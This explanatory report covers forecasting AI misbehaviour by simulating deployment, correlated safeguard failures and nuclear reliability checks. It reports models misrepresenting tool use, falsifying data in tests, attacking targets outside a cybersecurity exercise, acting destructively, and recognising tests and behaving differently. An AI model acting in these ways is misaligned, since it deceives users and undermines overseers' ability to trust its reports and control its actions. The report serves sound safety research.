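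The real test was GPT-5.4, for which the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results, so they could not have fitted either set of forecasts to those results. But anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts.

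Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and live rates by the smaller. If the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the error is 2 whether the live rate is 20 or 5. To avoid dividing by zero, they estimate each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of flagged replies and N the number checked. A ratio suits risk assessment, which multiplies its figures together, but this one does not show whether a forecast was too high or dangerously low.

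### Forecasts against live rates

OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of category and model, the logarithms of the forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The median error is also about 1.5 either way. These are eight of the 20 categories:

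| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast from simulation | GPT-5.2 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

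The simulation's forecast was very accurate for lying about tools, which became three times as common. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The live rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast.

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates overall, but its average score was slightly worse. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the live counts, which gives common behaviours a lot of weight. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average score. The researchers had originally registered a GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts of 74 instead of 267.7, a copying error that favoured their method. They corrected it after seeing the results, but the simulation had no statistically significant lead even before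 the correction.

The simulation was more useful when rates changed substantially. Its estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. An assessor does not know beforehand which categories will change that much.

The simulation also predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts from real use that made earlier models misbehave. That test covers only nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, the rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where they drew no violations from any of the models and so could not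 show a change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The simulation looks better on each count, though the numbers are small.

For GPT-5.4, the forecast was wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in nine categories, and it was too low in all nine. A risk assessment that used these forecasts would have underestimated the risk far more often than it seriously overestimated it.

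### Where the errors came from

Forecasts can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live one, or because users have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The inputs then matched real use, so they could attribute a gap between the simulated and live rates to the environment. They measured the effect of the inputs by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users with its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users.

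The total error is the product of these two effects, so they can partly cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by accident.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The prediction for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that they generated replies through different software from what serves users, a problem they say they have since fixed. It is encouraging that the environment was the main source of these errors, because a developer can measure environment error before a release by replaying the current model's conversations, but nobody can collect the next model's conversations in advance.

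In a typical category, failure rates varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during that time. The researchers think that using only the most recent conversations would probably improve the forecasts.

### Models that recognise tests

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It flagged 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

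A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests for scheming or cheating, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about graders or oversight in 62% to 76% of the samples from those tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. The rates in simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all the measures.

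How much this changes behaviour is less clear. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. It also found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put such awareness into words, so counts of it based on written reasoning are probably too low. Anthropic has sometimes judged a test too recognisable to trust. Its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), left out the full results of a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model often wrote that it was being tested.

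Outside evaluators had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Allowing only for chance, Astra's rate on this task is between about 0.10% and 0.27%. But across Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

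A model that recognizes a test could also behave worse in it than in real use. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and it may have attacked only because it believed that nobody would be harmed, though the institute has not established this. The thirtyfold difference also shows that a measured rate can depend heavily on one line of the instructions.

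### Agents that use tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read or change files and contact other services. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services.

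The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one, so a judge who could not tell them apart would be wrong half the time. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of the extra information.

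Convincing simulations were harder to produce for later models. The equivalent figure for Astra was 42.6%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, although those came from a mixture of models.

OpenAI used 54,218 of these tasks to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, or 53% fewer. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI left out tasks where either model mentioned a test, which suggests that awareness of being tested does not explain Astra's better result. But this check removes only the awareness that the models wrote down, and OpenAI found in the same report that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does.

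### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers usually cannot get a developer's records, so Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models. The resulting predictions had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's recent records. They were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

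The companion study by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, covered five models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but an error of that size could still move a scenario by a whole band in the risk assessment method described earlier.

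Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for the six categories most closely tied to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Their errors were about 37 times larger than those in the other categories. The exact number probably means little, because raw ratios become very large when one of the rates is close to zero, but these forecasts were also significantly worse on a score that allows for small counts. This is because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

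Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the misbehaviour categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts for concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll then replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. The researchers suggest that everyday failures may be a sign of more serious ones, or that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect everyday failures. The comparison shows only which models did better, and nobody can check whether the failure rates were right without the other developers' records.

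### Later forecasts and other laboratories

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but it has not yet repeated the full check. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates, for instance, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break OpenAI's harassment rules. It gives median errors of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misbehaviour, but these come from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations, so they measure only the environment error. OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the live rates because it had changed its simulation too much since the previous report. For coding agents inside the company, the simulation forecast more serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use found an increase of similar size.

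GPT-5.4 remains the only release for which OpenAI has compared blind forecasts with live rates across the full list of categories. No other laboratory appears to have published such a comparison. The closest is Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, summarised in notes called *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. Anthropic replayed transcripts from its coding tool, and the new model acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates this high suggest that the transcripts were unusually likely to provoke destructive acts. The notes do not compare these results with the model's rate of destructive acts in ordinary use.

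### What a replay leaves out

The forecast and the live rate can match even when both are wrong, because the same grader produces both. If it misses half of all lies before and after release, the two rates will match, but both will be half the true figure. Correcting for this requires separate evidence of the grader's accuracy. The graders for misbehaviour also rely on the model's written reasoning, so they will miss more if future models reason less openly.

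The sample of conversations has gaps too. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. People planning something harmful may well prefer some of these channels. Each simulation ends after one reply, so it does not show how a user would respond to a refusal and try again. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but those estimates covered ordinary traffic, in which determined attackers are rare.

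Conversations with an older model cannot show how people will use an ability that it lacked. The four models in the study were closely related and released over about seven months, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests algorithms that search for probable transcripts containing a chosen behaviour. These algorithms could help with rare failures, but someone has to specify the behaviour first.

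Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues calculated that an audit of 700,000 live conversations would very probably find any new type that occurred at least once in 35,000 conversations, assuming the audit never missed a type that appeared ten times. The main evidence that such an audit can find new types is that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. That was a fairly easy case, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misbehaviour in the study.

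Suppose the invented service from the worked example handles 100 million messages a year. The 1,000 dangerous answers that reach its filter are one in 100,000 messages, so a simulation of a million messages would contain about ten, enough for a rough check on how often dangerous answers reach the filter. At the assumed miss rate, one dangerous answer a year gets past the filter, so the simulation would have about a 1% chance of containing such a miss.

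## When can the failure probabilities of separate safeguards be multiplied?

A developer who cannot test a whole chain of safeguards for long enough may test each one separately and multiply their failure probabilities. As in the worked example, the product is right only if each probability applies to what the earlier safeguards let through.

The chance that safeguards A, B and C all fail is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), where "given" means counting only the cases in which the earlier safeguards failed. If A is the model and B is the filter, testing the filter alone measures P(B), its miss rate on the answers the tester chose. P(B) equals P(B given A) if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure by the model does not change the filter's chance of a miss.

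### Hard inputs

Suppose two filters each miss 0.1% of dangerous answers. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same answer 1 time in a million. Now suppose instead that 99% of the answers are easy and neither filter ever misses them, while each filter misses 10% of the hard 1%. Each filter's overall miss rate is still 1% × 10%, or 0.1%, so separate tests would give the same results as before. But any answer that gets past the first filter must be a hard one, which the second filter has a 10% chance of missing, so both filters miss 0.1% × 10% of the answers, or 1 in 10,000. A third filter of the same kind would reduce the figure to 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in a billion if all three filters' misses were independent.

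The filters in this example do not influence each other. They fail together only because the same answers are hard for each of them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general result for separately written versions of a program. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input x. Two versions chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all the inputs in use, the chance of a joint failure is the mean of θ², which equals the square of the mean of θ plus its variance. In the filter example, the square of the mean is 0.000001 and the variance is 0.000099, so the variance accounts for 99% of the joint failures. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is rare in practice.

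Safeguards are less likely to fail together if they tend to fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Miller showed this in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* by extending the theory to versions developed by different methods. If no answer were hard for both filters, they would never miss the same one. An assessor who doesn't know which answers are hard for both can conclude only that the filters fail together no more often than either one fails, so the joint failure probability could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000.

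### The filter in the worked example

Suppose the filter in the invented service misses 5% of the answers that the model should not have given. Of the 1,000 such answers a year, 50 get past the filter instead of one, and the reviewer passes five of them. The service then causes 0.005 serious harms a year, which is 50 times the original risk, or one harm every 200 years instead of one every 10,000.

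A separate test could still have given a miss rate of 0.1% if only 2% of the tester's dangerous answers resembled the ones the model really gives, and the filter missed 5% of those and none of the others. The reviewer's figure has the same weakness. If the reviewer passes half of the answers that the filter has missed, the risk rises another fivefold, to one serious harm every 40 years.

The developer can measure the right figure by running the safeguards in order. 100,000 dangerous requests should produce about 1,000 wrong answers. The filter would miss about 50 of these if its miss rate is 5% and about one if it is 0.1%, so the test easily distinguishes the two rates. Confirming 0.1% would take 2,995 wrong answers without a miss, which requires about 300,000 requests. Testing the reviewer this way is harder because a good filter lets very few wrong answers through to test it with.

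### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence is by Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

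Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the joint failures involved programs from both universities. In a questionnaire, the students largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. However, programs that shared a fault did not necessarily fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when precision is limited. This mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

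The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of running several versions of a program, and three former students argued that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. They thought a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

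Knight and Leveson (1990) answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They said the UCLA study had counted identical faults, not simultaneous failures. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults cannot test independence. They also pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Their best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs, which also rejected independence. That study used a development method close to UCLA's, and its team included one of the critics.

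Using several versions still greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Their average program failed on about 1 input in 1,400, while an average group of three, taking a majority vote, failed on about 1 in 25,000. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have implied about 1 in a million for the group. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the later research in *Modelling software design diversity*. They found clear evidence that diverse versions improve reliability but no agreement about how much, and they considered the benefit hard to work out for any particular system.

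### Shared errors among language models

Language models may be more alike than students are, since they learn from much of the same text. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents instead of students. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language tried, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those programs had no failures on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and it appeared in programs in all three languages.

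Majority voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of all the individual failures came from a single bad program, which two good programs can always outvote. Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by twelve models for 224 contest problems. On average, 66% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain, and this rose to 72% for tests of extreme or unusual inputs. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the gain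 was only 24% of that allowed by independence. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so a developer who creates two safeguards by prompting one model in two ways should probably not count them as independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often models give the same wrong answer, comparing 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

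These percentages cannot be used directly in a risk calculation, because they do not measure how often a second model fails when the first has failed. Shared mistakes matter more when one model grades another, because the grader will mark them as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. A developer who uses an AI grader to count failures may therefore undercount them.

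In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, or about 1 in 60. If their errors were independent, all 15 would be wrong on only about 1 in 33,000 questions, even if each model had just a 50% chance of being right. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the difference. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, though part of that gap may come from giving weak models an equal vote.

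Different language models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. If the errors are of similar size, averaging three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15% at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% at 0.2. Risk figures from simulated experts, such as the five that Murray and colleagues created with one language model, therefore call for caution, because agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

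None of these studies measured how often an output filter misses answers that a model should not have given. Their results still make independence a poor default assumption when both safeguards are language models.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers use a simple model, the beta-factor model, to allow for common-cause failures, in which two or more components fail for one shared reason. In this model, a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the similar components at once, and the rest are independent. If two components each fail with probability Q, the probability that both fail is approximately ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ. The first term is the probability that both fail independently, and the second is the probability that a shared cause disables both.

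| β | Both fail, if Q is 1 in 1,000 | Both fail, if Q is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 990,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 99,900 |

Even a β of 1% makes joint failure about 11 times as likely as it would be if the components were independent, when Q is 1 in 1,000. Making each component ten times more reliable improves an independent pair a hundredfold, but improves the pair only about tenfold if β is 10%. The two filters that shared a hard 1% of answers behave almost exactly like a pair with a β of 10%. The two approaches differ for three components because the beta-factor model assumes that every shared cause disables all of them. Under that assumption, a third filter would barely help. More detailed models let a shared cause disable only some of the components.

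The model was made for similar components, such as two identical pumps. A language model, a filter and a human reviewer have very different failure rates, so for the worked example it is simpler to estimate directly what share of the language model's wrong answers the filter misses.

Engineers estimate β from operating records. If a record of paired pumps contains 90 failures of a single pump and 5 events in which both pumps failed from the same cause, then 10 of the 100 pump failures were shared, so β is about 10%. With real records, an analyst also has to judge whether two failures had the same cause and how to count a component that was damaged but still running.

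The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of such events. Its *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* (2003) covers the emergency diesel generators that supply a nuclear plant when outside power fails. It lists 138 events at US plants between 1980 and 2000. In 22 of them, every generator in the group failed. Faults in design, construction, installation or manufacture caused about a third of the events. Human error caused 22% of all the events but nine of the 22 in which every generator failed. Operators discovered 65% of the events through testing and only 9% when they needed the generators. No event repeated an earlier one, so the record can help estimate how often shared failures will happen but is a poor guide to what will cause the next one.

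There seems to be no comparable public database for AI safeguards, and a long test with no joint failures is a weak substitute. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives the example of program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still probably contain no joint failures, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

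### Bayesian networks and their cost

A Bayesian network includes shared causes in the calculation. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table for each item giving its probability under every combination of its causes. In the worked example, one shared cause might be the requester's skill in writing the request. With the earlier mix of one skilled request in 20, and compliance rates of 10.5% for skilled requests and 0.5% for others, the model gives 525 wrong answers a year to skilled requests and 475 to others. If the filter misses 9.5% of the first group and none of the second, about 50 of the 1,000 wrong answers get past it, which matches the 5% miss rate used above.

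If users change so that one request in five is skilled, an assessor who multiplied the new average compliance rate of 2.5% by the filter's old miss rate of 5% would expect 125 answers a year to get past the filter. The network gives about 200, because skilled requests make both safeguards more likely to fail.

This small network needs five figures instead of two, and someone has to find evidence for each. Larger networks need many more figures. For example, an item with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

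Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that most current AI risk models assume independence, rarely with good reason. This is their judgement of the field, not a count of published models, and it concerns the uncertain figures that go into a model more than the failures of safeguards. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection, so an assessor who underestimates one ability is likely to underestimate the other. Suppose two figures each have a 10% chance of being ten times too low. The chance that their product is 100 times too low is 1% if the errors are independent, but 10% if they have the same cause and always occur together.

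Dropping the independence assumption means considering how each pair of parameters might be related. A model with five parameters has ten pairs, and one with ten parameters has 45. Data are scarce for most of these relationships, so experts would have to estimate them. Jackson and colleagues warn that the added uncertainty can defeat the purpose of including the relationships, and they see this as a strong reason to build models with fewer parameters.

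## How do nuclear and process plants check the reliability they assumed?

Nuclear engineers also multiply figures that no test before start-up could confirm. Unlike AI developers, they have decades of operating records to compare with those figures, and rules that require them to keep checking. In the 1990s, analysts made this comparison for two safety systems and found that many assumptions were about right, but a few were wrong by a factor of five or more.

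### From the assessment to the running plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects the designer and operator of a new reactor to run a reliability assurance programme, which is meant to keep the real plant consistent with its risk assessment. NRC's *Standard Review Plan 17.4 Reliability Assurance Program* (2014) describes what the regulator's staff look for. In outline, the programme has four steps:

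1. Select the equipment. The designer lists the equipment that matters most to risk, using the PRA, studies of severe accidents, experience at other plants and a panel of experts. The list can include equipment that does not officially count as safety equipment.
2. Record the assumptions. Some are reliability figures, but others are conditions. For example, an assessment may assume that a pump room will stay cool enough for the pumps to work even if the room's cooling fails.
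3. Control changes. When someone changes the design or a procedure, the people responsible for the risk assessment must hear about it and update their assumptions. They must then tell everyone who relies on those assumptions.
4. Monitor the equipment. Before loading fuel, the operator identifies the main ways in which each item could fail and takes account of them in its testing and maintenance programmes. Once the plant is running, the operator tracks the equipment's performance and condition.

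The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Reliability assurance programme guidebook for advanced light water reactors* (2001) also separates a design programme from an operating one.

In the United States, the fourth step relies heavily on a regulation called the maintenance rule. Operators must set performance goals for important equipment, check whether it meets them, and take corrective action when it doesn't. They must review the results at least every two years. They must also weigh the failures that maintenance prevents against the time it keeps equipment out of service.

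### Comparing a figure with itself

The NRC warns that it may not be useful for an operator to check an assessment by estimating the reliability of each installed item and comparing it with the assumed figure. Both figures may be highly uncertain, and they may have the same basis.

Suppose an assessment takes a pump's 1% failure probability from an industry database. If an engineer later estimates the installed pump's reliability from the same database, the answer will again be 1%, however good or bad the pump is. An AI developer would make a similar mistake by taking the filter's 0.1% miss rate from a supplier's test set and then checking it on the same test set.

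A useful check needs evidence that did not go into the original figure. For equipment already in service, the obvious source is the record of how it performed when needed.

### From event reports to failure figures

US nuclear plants must report certain events to the NRC, including serious failures and automatic starts of safety systems. Analysts at a national laboratory in Idaho used these reports to study two systems. *Emergency Diesel Generator Power System Reliability 1987–1993* (Grant, Poloski and colleagues, 1996) covers the diesel generators that provide backup power. *Auxiliary/Emergency Feedwater System Reliability, 1987–1995* (Poloski, Grant and colleagues, 1998) covers the pumps that supply water to the steam generators when the main supply stops, so that the steam generators can keep removing heat from the reactor.

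Before counting failures, demands or running hours, the analysts had to decide what belonged to each component. A diesel generator included its engine, its fuel supply, the breaker that connects it to the plant and the device that switches on equipment in the right order, but not the direct-current supply to its controls. This boundary has to match the one in the risk assessment. If the assessment has a separate figure for a pump's power supply, an analyst who also records power failures as pump failures will count them twice.

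Grant and colleagues next decided what counted as a demand on the generators. They included real losses of voltage and the tests that plants ran about every 18 months, which reproduced the whole response. They excluded the monthly tests, which did not exercise the automatic start circuits or the device that switches on equipment.

Poloski and colleagues left out tests of the feedwater pumps because they could have worked out how many tests took place, but not how many failed. If one pump failed a test, the plant usually did not have to report it as long as the other pumps worked and the repair was quick. The analysts also had to infer some real demands. If a report described a water level low enough to start the pumps, they counted a start even if the report did not mention one.

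Many reports described broken rules, such as an overdue test or a missing earthquake support, rather than broken equipment. The analysts did not count these as failures if the equipment would still have worked. Some cases depended on how long the equipment had to run. A turbine with an oil leak might last the 15 minutes that a real event required, but not the 24 hours assumed in a risk assessment. The analysts would count it as a success for the 15-minute run and a failure for the 24-hour run.

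Finally, the analysts had to decide which records to pool, since most plants had too few failures for a reliable estimate. They looked for differences between plants, between years and between sources of data. If they could estimate how much plants varied, they gave each plant its own figure, based partly on other plants' records. Otherwise, they used one pooled figure. Plants' own risk assessments had often pooled all the generators at a site. Grant and colleagues found differences between reactors at four of 11 sites with more than one reactor, which the pooled figures had hidden.

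The Idaho laboratory now keeps a permanent database for the NRC. One engineer enters each record, a second checks it, and twice a year the software picks random samples for another review (St. Germain, 2017, *US Reactor Operating Experience Data*). Plants describe failures inconsistently, so the engineers judge each report against a single definition. They also group documents by plant and date to avoid counting one event twice.

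### Emergency diesel generators

Grant and colleagues based their main estimates on plants that had to report test failures. They found 50 failures in 181 real demands and 682 full tests, and estimated from these that a generator would fail to complete an eight-hour job 6.9% of the time. Allowing for failures that staff could correct without repairs lowered the estimate to 4.4%, with a 90% uncertainty interval of 1.6% to 8.3%.

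They then compared their results with the risk assessments of 29 plants. These figures leave out quick corrections by staff:

| How the generator fails | Average in risk assessments | Estimate from records |
|---|---|---|
| Does not start | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Stops during an 8-hour run | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Stops during a 24-hour run | 13% | 4.0% |
| Is out of service for maintenance | 2.1% | 3.1% |

The assessments were accurate about starting and eight-hour runs, but too pessimistic by a factor of about three about 24-hour runs. The study's summary gives this factor as 30, and NRC's *Emergency Diesel Generator Executive Summary* repeats that number, but it does not fit the study's own figures.

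The gap arises because about 80% of the assessments used one hourly failure rate for the whole run. The average was 0.59% per hour, which gives about 13% over 24 hours. In the records, generators failed at a rate of 2.5% per hour for the first half hour, 0.18% from then until 14 hours, and 0.025% after that. Over 24 hours this comes to (0.5 × 2.5%) + (13.5 × 0.18%) + (10 × 0.025%), or about 3.9%.

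Maintenance, rather than breakdowns, accounted for about 70% of the 4.4% figure. In three of 112 real demands at plants that were not shut down, the generator was out of service for maintenance. Grant and colleagues estimated the probability of this at 3.1%, while the technical basis for the NRC's rule on station blackout, a loss of all alternating-current power, had assumed 0.7%.

This difference changed which plants met their targets. Each generator was supposed to work at least 95% or 97.5% of the time, depending on the plant. When maintenance was ignored, all 44 plants with the lower target met it, as did 18 of the 19 with the higher one. When maintenance was included, 40 of the 44 met the lower target, and none of the 19 met the higher one.

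The full tests could not have revealed this problem, because plants do not usually start a test while a generator is out for maintenance. An AI filter could have the same weakness if its developer turns it off during updates, or if the service sends unchecked answers when the filter is overloaded. Testing how accurately the filter classifies answers would not reveal either problem.

*Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Schroeder, 2018) gives a later maintenance figure of about 1.5%, based on data from 2002 to 2015. The maintenance rule, which took effect in 1996, may have helped lower the figure. But the earlier 3.1% was based on only three events, and its 90% interval (1.0% to 6.2%) includes the later figure.

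Schroeder also examined a long-standing concern that the database's published failure rates might not apply to real emergencies, because more than 95% of the demands on diesel generators are tests. The numbers of failures in real demands were consistent with the published rates for starting, taking up the load and continuing to run. This is encouraging for any developer who can make a test reproduce the whole job, but real demands are such a small share of the data that the check could have missed a modest difference.

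Even in this mature database, the definition of failure has changed. Earlier updates gave partial weight to faults that would probably have stopped a generator during a 24-hour run, while the 2018 report counted only definite failures. Someone comparing the two could mistake the change in counting for an improvement in reliability.

### Auxiliary feedwater systems

In nine years, the auxiliary feedwater systems at 72 US plants faced 1,117 real demands, and no system failed completely. By the zero-failure rule, this shows with 95% confidence that the average failure probability was below 0.27%.

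Poloski and colleagues combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts in fault trees. For the short runs that real events required, this gave an average failure probability of 0.0034%, about 80 times lower than the bound. Figures for individual plants ranged from 0.00015% to 0.062%. Confirming the average by testing would take about 88,000 demands without a failure, or roughly 700 years at the rate these plants experienced them.

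The records therefore support the figures for individual parts much better than they support the result for the whole system, which also depends on estimates of common-cause failure. In designs with at least three pumps driven in different ways, common causes accounted for 72% to 99% of the estimated failure probability. Designs with three electric pumps and a steam turbine pump were not significantly more reliable than those with one fewer electric pump.

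To compare the records with plants' own risk assessments, Poloski and colleagues used the assessments' longer running time, which was usually 24 hours:

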